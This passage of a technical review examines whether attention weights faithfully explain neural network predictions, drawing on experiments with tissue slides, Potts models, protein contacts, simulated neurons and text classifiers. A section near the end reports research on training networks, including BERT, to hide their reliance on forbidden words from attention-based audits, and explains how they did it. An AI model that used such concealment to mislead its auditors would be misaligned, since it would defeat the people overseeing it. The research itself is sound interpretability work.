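| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 0.04 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the attention weights did better than chance in every case but were far from perfect. Some of the shortfall on the Gaussian data is unavoidable because the kinds overlap, though a detector given the three centres would still score about 0.92 with the simple label and at least 0.89 with AND. The attention weights averaged 0.75 and 0.59, respectively.

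The AND label gave the lowest average on all three types of data, though only barely on the cells. One likely reason is that a positive AND bag contains two relevant kinds, which both need higher weights, while a positive bag under the XOR or simple label contains only one.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of the attention map's quality. On the Gaussian data with the simple label, every network classified every validation bag correctly, so accuracy could not distinguish good maps from bad ones. Yet the best and worst maps for one configuration differed by 0.74 in AUROC. The worst network therefore scored at most 0.26, which means its weights tended to be higher for irrelevant elements than for relevant ones. Accuracy was somewhat predictive for the other two Gaussian labels, but its correlation with map quality was close to zero for digits and cells.

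This is less surprising given how the bags were made. With the simple label, about half the elements of a positive bag are relevant, so even an unweighted average of its codes should differ quite a lot from that of a negative bag. The network can also make up for small weights with large values, and the training doesn't force the weights to concentrate on the relevant elements. Haab and colleagues say that other proportions gave similar results except in extreme cases, such as when one kind of element is very rare. Tissue slides with only a few tumour patches are such a case.

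To remove bad maps, Haab and colleagues averaged the attention weights of 20 networks. This removed all the bad maps in six of the nine cases when the networks shared the same settings, and in seven when the settings were mixed. It helped less with AND on Gaussian data and digits, and they suspect that the networks disagreed too much there for an average to work. The averaged map is a better guide to which elements are relevant in the data, but it doesn't describe how any one of the 20 networks reached its prediction, so it is more useful for a biologist looking for new cell types than for a doctor checking a particular diagnosis.

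The study doesn't test whether attention shows dependence between pairs of elements, because attention pooling gives each element only one weight. AND and XOR have the same relevant elements but opposite interactions, so a bag containing both kinds of element has the same ideal attention map under either rule. The study also tests importance only indirectly, because the researchers marked an element as relevant if its kind appears in the rule, even though removing that element alone would usually not change the label.

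### A physics model with known couplings

To test pairs, we need data in which the true pairwise structure is known. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, took theirs from statistical physics. In a Potts model, each of several sites has one of several "colours", and some pairs of sites influence each other. Every arrangement s of colours has an energy,

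E(s) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(sᵢ, sⱼ)

and arrangements with lower energy are more probable. Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between sites i and j, and U gives the compatibility of two colours. The matrix J is the planted answer, and an attention map should reproduce it.

Rende and colleagues used 20 sites, 20 colours (to match the 20 common amino acids) and couplings of either 0 or 1. They generated 3,000 sequences and trained networks to predict the colour of a hidden site from the others. Even with this simple setup, the couplings are not easy to find. *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (2025) explains that, in general, we observe only the combined effect of all the partners and have to work backwards to the individual pairs.

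For a Potts model, the correct prediction has a simple form. The score of colour c at hidden site i is

β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(c, sⱼ)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly energy affects probability. A softmax over the colours turns these scores into probabilities.

Now consider a single attention layer whose weights depend only on the positions of the two sites and whose value vectors depend only on the colours. Rende and colleagues call this factored attention. If V(c, sⱼ) is the entry for colour c in the value vector of site j, the layer's score for colour c at site i is

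Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(c, sⱼ)

This is the same expression, with the attention weights A in place of βJ and the value table V in place of U. To predict well, the layer's attention weights have to encode the couplings, because nothing else in the layer can represent which sites are connected. Training the layer to predict hidden sites is also equivalent to the pseudo-likelihood method, an established statistical method for estimating Potts couplings. Its estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows.

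Rende and colleagues report that, with enough data, this layer reached the lowest possible test loss in the experiment and recovered J perfectly. When there were few sequences, adding more raised the test loss to a peak before it fell.

The softmax limits how closely A can match J. Attention weights are positive and each row sums to one, while V can only rescale all the rows by the same factor. So one head can match the couplings exactly only if none are negative and every site's couplings have the same total. If some pairs of sites attracted each other and others repelled, the layer would need at least two heads, and no single attention matrix would equal J.

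Standard transformers did worse. They add a position code to each colour code, so their weights and value vectors both depend on colour and position. With one layer, the transformer did not reach the lowest possible loss, and its map only partly resembled J. With three layers, it predicted better, but the average map of its last two layers was no longer readable as J. The one-layer map might be flawed partly because the network had not fully learned the rule, but that doesn't explain why the map became less readable with three layers, since the predictions improved.

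This result doesn't apply to every kind of set, because it depends on site 7 being the same site, with the same partners, in every sequence. Genes in a cell and neurons in a recording also have fixed identities, so a network can learn one weight for each pair. Cells in a tumour sample have no fixed identities, so the weights between them have to depend on what the cells contain, as in the standard transformer.

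### Contacts in proteins

Proteins provide a real version of the Potts experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so positions far apart in the chain can end up touching. When two positions touch, a mutation at one often requires a compensating mutation at the other, so the two come to vary together over evolution. Biologists have long predicted these contacts by fitting Potts models to families of related proteins. The true contacts come from measured structures and are usually defined as pairs of positions within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other.

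*Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (Bhattacharya, Thomas et al., 2022) compared several models on 748 protein families. For a chain of L positions, it measured precision as the share of a model's L highest-scoring pairs that were real contacts. Median precision was 0.47 for Potts models and 0.46 for factored attention. ProtBERT-BFD, a 30-layer transformer trained on a large protein database, reached 0.48 using the six of its 480 heads that best matched known contacts. A standard single attention layer did worse than all of these, whether a family had few known sequences or many. The paper's 2021 version was titled *Single Layers of Attention Suffice to Predict Protein Contacts*, which is true of factored attention but not of standard attention.

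The comparison isn't entirely fair to standard attention. For factored attention, Bhattacharya and colleagues multiplied each head's weights by its value table, added up the heads, and measured the size of the result for each pair. The successful "attention map" therefore combined weights and values. For the standard layer, they averaged the heads' raw attention maps, so some of the gap could come from ignoring the values.

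Proteins also suit the softmax well. In the 15,051 structures that Bhattacharya and colleagues examined, 80% of positions had four contacts or fewer, so a row of weights concentrated on a few partners roughly matches the true pattern of contacts. If a position had 50 equally important partners, each would get a weight of only 0.02.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, found contacts in the attention of ESM-1b, a large standard transformer trained to fill in hidden amino acids without structural data. They made each of its 660 attention maps symmetric and subtracted the background level of each row and column. They then used 20 proteins of known structure to fit a logistic regression that combined the maps into one prediction for each pair of amino acids. The regression was designed to ignore unhelpful heads, and it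 kept 102 of the 660.

They tested the result on 14,842 other proteins. For pairs at least 24 positions apart, they measured the share of the top L predictions that were real contacts. Gremlin is a standard program for fitting Potts models.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| Gremlin, same sequence database as ESM-1b | 31.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of best 5 heads | 35.0% |
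| ESM-1b, average of best 10 heads | 38.5% |
| Gremlin, larger set of sequences | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, regression on all heads | 41.1% |

The information about contacts must already have been in the attention maps, not learned by the regression from known structures, because Rao and colleagues could fit the regression with one known structure or none. A regression fitted to a single protein averaged 35.6%, although the result depended a lot on which protein they chose. One fitted to Gremlin's predictions, with no real structures, reached 39.9%.

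But Rao and colleagues needed a list of known contacts to find the right maps. One head had a strong positive correlation with contacts between nearby positions and an equally strong negative correlation with contacts between distant ones, so a large weight in that head could be evidence for or against a contact. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found the closest match to contacts in the deepest layers. That gives researchers a rough idea of where to look, but without some known contacts they would have little basis for choosing among 660 maps.

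Unlike Haab and colleagues, Rao and colleagues found that networks better at their training task also had better maps. The two results are compatible. Rao and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and stages of training, and fitted a new combination of heads for each one. Haab and colleagues compared networks that were nearly all good at the task, and used the single map each one produced.

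Some of the apparent errors may also have been correct. Most of the false contacts were within a few positions of a true one. In one example, ESM-1b identified pairs that touch when two copies of the protein join, which the structure of a single copy doesn't show.

### Attention against perturbation

The Categorical Jacobian tests more directly which positions a protein model connects. It replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. It needs no known contacts, but it requires running the model about 19 times for every position in the chain.

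*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared this method with a simple average of ten attention heads that were chosen using ten proteins of known structure. The main test used 29 proteins unlikely to resemble any in the training data of the model, ESM-2. Of each method's top L/2 long-range pairs, 45.9% were real contacts for the averaged heads and 36.9% for the perturbation method. The best single head scored 39.6%, but its lead over perturbation was not statistically significant.

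Both methods had scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher on an older benchmark. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much of the earlier success came from overlap with the training data, because the new proteins may also have been harder.

Thorstenson attributes the advantage of attention to choosing heads with known contacts, not to averaging them. With 50 labelled proteins, a fitted regression and a plain average did equally well. (Thorstenson also reports that Rao and colleagues found averaging better than their regression, but their figures for ESM-1b show the reverse, 38.5% against 41.1%.)

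The experiment doesn't establish Thorstenson's further suggestion that the perturbations merely reconstruct what the attention patterns already represent. It scores both methods on real contacts, which are facts about proteins, not about the model. If the model's prediction at one position depends on another position that isn't in contact with it, the perturbation method would correctly detect the dependence but be marked wrong. The selected heads, however, are the ones that matched contacts. The result is good evidence that attention can help find contacts, but not that it is the better guide to what the model depends on.

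Both approaches failed on ProGen2, a family of protein models in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. On the larger of the two versions tested, the heads scored 11.2% and a variant of the perturbation method scored 5.6%. Thorstenson suspects the one-way attention caused this, but notes that these models also differ from the others in their training data and design.

### Simulated neurons

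Simulated neurons allow a similar test in a system that changes over time. The researcher decides which neurons are connected, simulates their activity and trains a model to predict what happens next. *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* (Lu, Tabassum and colleagues, 2023) does this for 160 random networks of 5 to 40 neurons.

They designed their transformer so that information could pass between neurons at only one point. In the first stage, each neuron attended only to its own history. In the second stage, the prediction for each neuron attended to the histories of all of them. If neuron i gets almost no weight in the second stage, its past can hardly affect the prediction for neuron j. (A large weight still doesn't prove an effect.)

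Lu and colleagues summed these weights over time steps and heads, then averaged the sums over test samples and ten retrained models. They compared the result with the true connections and with a standard linear method based on Granger causality, which tests whether one neuron's past improves the prediction of another's future. The two methods did about equally well with 5 or 10 neurons, and attention was clearly better with 20 or 40. Lu and colleagues stress that this result depends on keeping the neurons' histories separate until the final attention step.

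A later model, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NetFormer*, restricts the network further. As *POCO* (2025) describes it, the predicted activity at the next time step is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + xₜ

where xₜ is the current activity of all the neurons and A is the attention matrix. There is no value matrix and no later layer, so each weight is, by construction, the effect of one neuron's current activity on another's predicted activity, as long as A itself stays fixed.

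An ordinary transformer did much worse at a similar task. In *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, Kodama and Loparo (2025) simulated 300 neurons, including three hubs with unusually strong outgoing connections. They trained Neuroformer, a multilayer transformer in which each element is a single spike. To score each pair of neurons, they added up the attention between the two neurons' spikes across layers and divided by the number of times it could have occurred.

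The squared correlation between attention weights and the true connection strengths was 0.110, compared with 0.262 for a generalized linear model, a much simpler statistical method. Some of this gap is expected, because inhibitory connections have negative strengths and attention weights can't be negative.

The attention weights were better at showing which neurons receive input from the same sources, with a squared rank correlation with the truth of 0.670. Kodama and Loparo see this as a sign that attention captures higher-order structure. But shared input may be fairly easy to detect in this network, because three hubs drive much of it, and the linear model scored nearly as well, at 0.636.

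### Conditions for recovering pairs

Where attention weights recovered the planted pairs without help, the network was designed so that it could represent those pairs only through its attention weights. Factored attention has one layer, and its weights depend only on the identity of the two sites. The transformer for simulated neurons lets information cross between neurons only once. In both networks, the rows and columns of the attention matrix stand for the original elements rather than mixtures of them.

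Less restricted attention has mostly failed to recover the known connections. *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* (2026) tried a transformer module for learning the couplings in simulated physical systems on a lattice, but the weights did not match the true couplings. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) compared attention with the known connections in graph data, using the F1 score, which is high only if attention picks out most of the true connections and few false ones. The score was below 4% when elements could attend freely, and between 28% and 86% when the design biased attention towards the graph. In both designs, it fell as the networks got deeper. The low scores are not conclusive, since a network may be able to do its task without using most of the connections.

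The protein models are the main exception, as they have dozens of layers and no such restrictions. Researchers could use known contacts to choose which of these models' heads to read. Theory gives another reason why a single head may not be enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) identifies a problem called head collapse, in which several heads give most of their weight to the same causes of an element and very little to the others. The combined map then misses real connections, however many heads there are.

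More data doesn't always help. In a test on synthetic gene networks, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that the correlation between attention and the true network fell from 0.847 with 200 cells to 0.623 with 2,000, as the cells became more varied.

Some recent methods find the planted graph using a trained transformer's gradients instead of its attention weights. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) measure how sensitive each forecast is to small changes in each past input. They prove that these gradients recover the true causal graph under standard assumptions, and report much better results than existing methods on difficult simulated systems. *Transforming Causality* (2025) also builds its graph from gradients. A gradient reflects the value vectors, the skip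 connections and every later layer, so it can also detect a dependence that passes through a third element.

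## Changing the attention weights and keeping the input

In 2019, several groups of language researchers tested more directly whether attention explains a prediction. They replaced the attention weights in a trained network, kept the input the same, and checked whether the prediction changed. If a network classifies a film review as negative because it attends to the word "waste", then making it attend to something else should change the prediction.

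Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer, not transformers. A recurrent network, often an LSTM, processes a text in order and produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. The attention layer averages the hidden states, and a classifier takes the average as input. This is attention pooling, except that each hidden state already contains information about the surrounding words, and much of the dispute turned out to depend on this difference.

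### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

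To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one based on leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTM, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

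Most words in a 2,000-word discharge summary are irrelevant, so their order in any ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace concede this but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

They also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately and ignores word order, so the network is very close to attention pooling over a set. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, and agreement with leave-one-out scores rose by about 0.375 on average. Some agreement is inevitable because both measures contain the weight as a factor in a network this simple. This is probably the paper's most relevant result for anyone working with sets, and it is much more favourable to attention than the title.

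To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. The change was often tiny, even where one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then used an optimiser to search for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predicted probabilities within 0.01 of their original values (0.05 for question answering). For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with both sets of weights.

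Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence between the original and adversarial weights was close to the maximum. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from a discharge summary. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, and Jain and Wallace suspect that a few decisive words were responsible.

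Adversarial weights should be easy to find for two reasons. First, a two-class prediction is a single number, and the film reviews averaged 179 words, so the weights for a review of average length can change in 177 independent directions without affecting their sum or the output. This is an extreme case of the non-identifiability described earlier. Second, a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes with the raw score. A score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.010 and a score of −6.9 gives 0.001, so weights that moved the score 50% further from zero would still count as leaving the prediction unchanged.

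### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the output, whatever the encoder had already done to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the classifier again. This procedure is the removal experiment from the algebra above, applied to hidden states.

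Serrano and Smith's networks sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentences and a second that combined sentences into a document. In the hierarchical networks, they changed only the second layer's attention weights.

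The first test compared removing the hidden state with the largest weight to removing one chosen at random. Removing the state with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more, and most exceptions were close to ties. But the difference in effect was often negligible, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision of the hierarchical recurrent networks, although these networks typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

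Next they removed hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it quickly. They compared four:

- random order
- attention weight
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- the gradient multiplied by the weight

Ranking inputs by attention weight usually required fewer removals than random order, but often more than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

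This fits the algebra for attention pooling. With a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to an element's attention weight is the element's value for the decision, up to a factor that all elements share. The gradient ranking therefore uses only the values, and the attention ranking uses only the weights. The product of gradient and weight uses both, so it comes closer to the true effect of removing an element.

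Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. With a recurrent encoder over all the words, they often had to remove most of the hidden states before the decision flipped. They had to remove far fewer with an encoder that covered only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Their explanation is that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so no small group of them is essential. You can then learn little about a word from the weight on the hidden state in the same position.

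### A defence with four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute them, so they had not shown that any single network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same LSTM design on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks.

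In the first test, they trained the network with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On the two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped these datasets.

In the second, they trained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. For short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

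For the third test, they trained whole adversarial networks to match the original network's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Each adversary used one set of parameters for all texts. A setting λ controlled how much the difference in attention counted in training. With a low λ, the adversaries matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining datasets, with average attention divergences between 0.41 and 0.51. The table shows results for a higher λ.

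The fourth test used frozen attention weights from one network in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, the simpler network should perform better with them.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
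| LSTM adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Divergence of the adversary's weights | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

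Consistent adversaries exist for at least some tasks. An LSTM with very different attention weights was as accurate as the original on long reviews, but on the diabetes task, pushing the weights that far reduced performance more than making them all equal did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy this is.

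They take the fourth test as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that adversaries lose. The test shows that the LSTM gives more weight to informative words. But the adversary for long reviews scored 0.905 in its own LSTM, while the same weights scored only 0.700 in the word-by-word network. Presumably its encoder had carried the review's sentiment into the hidden states of uninformative words, which its attention then weighted heavily. The test therefore measures a property of the texts, whether the weighted words help predict the label, and can't establish that the original LSTM relied on those words.

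### An explanation or the explanation

The experiments reflect a disagreement about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace argue that if "waste" and "was" can each receive the weight without changing the output, a heat map shouldn't present either word as responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers an explanation, and that finding another doesn't make it false. They add that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't have to be unique, and people should judge whether it is plausible.

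Jain and Wallace accept that attention might provide a sufficient reason but not every reason, though they would prefer a model to highlight them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in turn, accept that uniqueness is a fair requirement if the goal is to understand how the model gets from inputs to outputs.

Requiring a unique explanation seems too strict for sets with redundant elements. If a tissue slide contains two patches of tumour and either is enough for the diagnosis, a map that highlights either one gives a true and sufficient reason. But the word "was" is not a reason to call a film bad, and the prediction stays the same only because the word's hidden state contains information from elsewhere in the review. A map that attributes this information to "was" therefore fails as an explanation even if we require only sufficient reasons.

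Both kinds of adversary are also weaker evidence about the original weights than they might seem. As Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, no network produces the weights that Jain and Wallace imposed, so nobody would have relied on them as an explanation. A trained adversary does produce its own weights, but it is a different network, and each network's weights could be faithful to its own calculations. The trained adversaries do show that accurate predictions are no evidence that an attention map highlights the right elements. Haab and colleagues found the same with networks retrained from different starting points.

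### Attention as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to explain why some researchers found attention uninformative and others found that it tracked grammar. They noticed that the negative results came mostly from text classification, where the input is a single sequence. There the query is a learned vector that stays the same for every input, so each hidden state's score depends only on that state. They argue that attention then acts as a gate, scaling each vector according to its own content. In translation, or in tasks with two texts, the score also depends on something else, such as the second text.

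They replaced the learned weights with equal, random or shuffled ones and measured the drop in performance:

- On single texts, training with equal weights cost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. Shuffling the weights of a trained network cost 4.2.
- On one task with sentence pairs, where the network had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, training with equal weights reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%.
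- On one translation dataset, training with equal weights reduced the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 20.9.

The large drop on sentence pairs follows from the networks' design. The classifier reads only a weighted average of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second sentence from the classifier, and 33.9% is roughly what guessing among three answers would achieve. The drop shows that the networks need attention, but it doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted words were the important ones.

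Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of question-answering examples. After the weights were shuffled, the network still classified 84% of the reviews correctly but answered only 24% of the questions correctly. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the reasoning in tasks with two texts, but not in tasks with one.

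The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from calling attention a gate. A nearly closed gate is useful evidence that little of that vector got through. The formula they analyse is also the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, with the same fixed query and tanh. If gating alone made weights uninformative, the weights on tissue patches would be uninformative too. But Jain and Wallace found that weights agreed fairly well with importance when the encoder kept the elements separate. The encoder's mixing of elements seems to be the bigger problem.

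The gate argument does not apply to self-attention, where each weight depends on both elements of a pair. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of BERT and of a translation transformer, adding one layer at a time, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including tasks on single texts. In the translation model, the largest drops came from disrupting the first decoder layer and the attention that connects the decoder to the source text. These results are good evidence that the networks use their attention, but weaker evidence about individual weights, because shuffling a whole layer disturbs every element at once and each later layer receives damaged input.

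### States the network never met

During training, a classifier learns from the averages that its own attention layer produces. When a researcher imposes other weights, the classifier may receive an average unlike any it has seen, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. For this reason, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after deleting some. Without rescaling, deleting a weight of 0.9 would have shrunk the average towards zero, which never happens in training because the weights always sum to one.

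Rescaling corrects the total of the weights but not the mixture. The experiments of Vashishth and colleagues, which imposed equal weights in two ways, give an idea of how much this matters. Accuracy on single texts fell by an average of 0.5 points when they trained the network with equal weights from the start, and by 3.9 when they imposed equal weights only after normal training. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the corresponding drops for one design were 0.5 and 6.3. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the mismatch between training and testing, not from any need for unequal weights.

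Training a network with equal attention weights shows whether the task needs attention, since the rest of the network can learn to compensate. This check also suits models of cells. Imposing equal weights after training shows whether that particular network depends on its attention, but the result reflects both the loss of information and the later layers' response to unfamiliar input.

The choice of replacement weights also matters. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) looks for altered weights that leave a translated word unchanged. Equal weights succeeded most often for function words, and setting the largest weight to zero succeeded most often for content words. Shuffling the weights was less effective than either, probably because it tends to put a large weight on a random source word, which adds misleading noise.

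Putting the network in an unfamiliar state is more likely to exaggerate the importance of the attention weights than to hide it. The possibility of such a state is therefore a stronger objection to experiments in which performance collapsed than to Jain and Wallace's, in which shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction.

### Training a network to hide its attention

Pruthi and colleagues asked whether someone could deliberately train a network to conceal what it uses. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms", and added a penalty to the training objective:

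penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention weight on forbidden words)

The penalty is close to zero when the forbidden words get almost no weight, and it grows without limit as their share approaches all of it. In one task, the network had to identify the gender of a biography's subject from pronouns. In another, it had to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, with the whole review forbidden. The first column of figures shows the accuracy the network could reach without the forbidden words.

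| Task and network | Accuracy without forbidden words | Normal training: accuracy (weight on forbidden words) | With penalty: accuracy (weight on forbidden words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no encoder | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment, no encoder | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |
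| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (under 0.001%) |

The networks that stayed accurate must still have been using the forbidden words. Only the two simpler sentiment networks failed to hide these words without losing accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect they were too small. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues also tried penalising whichever head gave the forbidden words the most weight, in case an auditor checked each head separately, and this worked too.

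Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the networks managed this. The LSTM passed the information to neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on all the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still identified the gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The network without an encoder couldn't pass information between states, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so they still decided the outcome when multiplied by tiny weights.

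The second trick works in any pooling network for sets, with no mixing between elements. Inspecting the weights alone would not reveal it, but multiplying each weight by the length of its vector probably would.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students predictions from an LSTM that told physicians from surgeons, using data in which gender was a strong clue. With the original attention weights highlighted, the students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the weights from the penalised network, they thought it had influenced none, although that network was about as accurate and still used gender. The students rated the trustworthiness of this highlighting at 2.67 out of 4, against 3.00 for the original. Weights from an adversary in the style of Wiegreffe and Pinter also hid the role of gender, but scored only 1.00 because they usually highlighted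 a single meaningless word. Three students is a very small sample, but auditors would have a problem whatever the students had said, because a developer who controls the training can largely choose what an attention map shows.

### Training on the difference between two sets of weights

Researchers have also changed the training to make attention more informative. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals that followed Jain and Wallace's critique, including guiding the weights during training and making them sparse, so that most are exactly zero. A more recent approach uses the altered weights as a training signal.

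Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, give a clear version for recognising emotions from patches of a face. For each input X, the network makes one prediction with its learned weights a and another with random weights ã. The difference is the effect of the attention:

effect = f(X, a) − f(X, ã)

The training objective includes a second loss that treats this difference as the prediction and compares it with the correct label. This loss is low when the learned weights favour the correct label more than random weights do. To get the random weights, Rašajski and colleagues draw a number from a standard normal distribution for each patch and apply a softmax. An earlier version for images, *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021), also tries equal weights,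 reversed weights and weights borrowed from other images.

In a large set, random weights of this kind give an average similar to the one equal weights give. For 10,000 patches, the randomly weighted average is typically about as close to the plain average as the average of 3,700 randomly chosen patches would be. The method therefore mostly rewards the network for doing better than it would with equal weights, much like using Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test as a training objective.

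However, the network can improve its score either by learning better weights or by making its classifier worse at handling random ones. The second makes the prediction depend more on attention without making the attention map more accurate. Such a network has been trained with random weights, but it has learned to do badly with them.

Rašajski and colleagues tested only performance. Adding this loss raised their combined score from 0.86 to 0.90 with one image encoder and from 1.13 to 1.16 with another, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

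*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sets of tissue patches. The paper reports that removing the most attended patches lowered its network's confidence more than it did with ordinary attention pooling. This is encouraging, although the network was trained to do something similar.

The same group later criticised random weights as too uncontrolled. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second attention layer alongside the first, with a shared encoder and classifier. The second layer has to reduce support for the correct label while keeping its scores close to those of the first, so its map should highlight patches that count against the diagnosis. They measured closeness in two ways, by the absolute difference between the scores (L1) and by the angle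 between them (cosine). They also ran their earlier random-weight method on the same slides.

| Measure | Ordinary attention pooling | Random weights | Learned second layer, L1 | Learned second layer, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype, AUROC | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Lung cancer subtype, AUROC | 97.6 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Lung cancer mutation, AUROC | 74.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
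| Metastasis, AUROC | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Attention map against marked tumour patches | 93.2 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 91.7 |

All figures are percentages. The last row uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the most heavily weighted patches are nearly all tumour and few tumour patches are missed. By this measure, training against random weights did not improve the map, and the learned second layer improved or worsened it depending on how closeness was measured.

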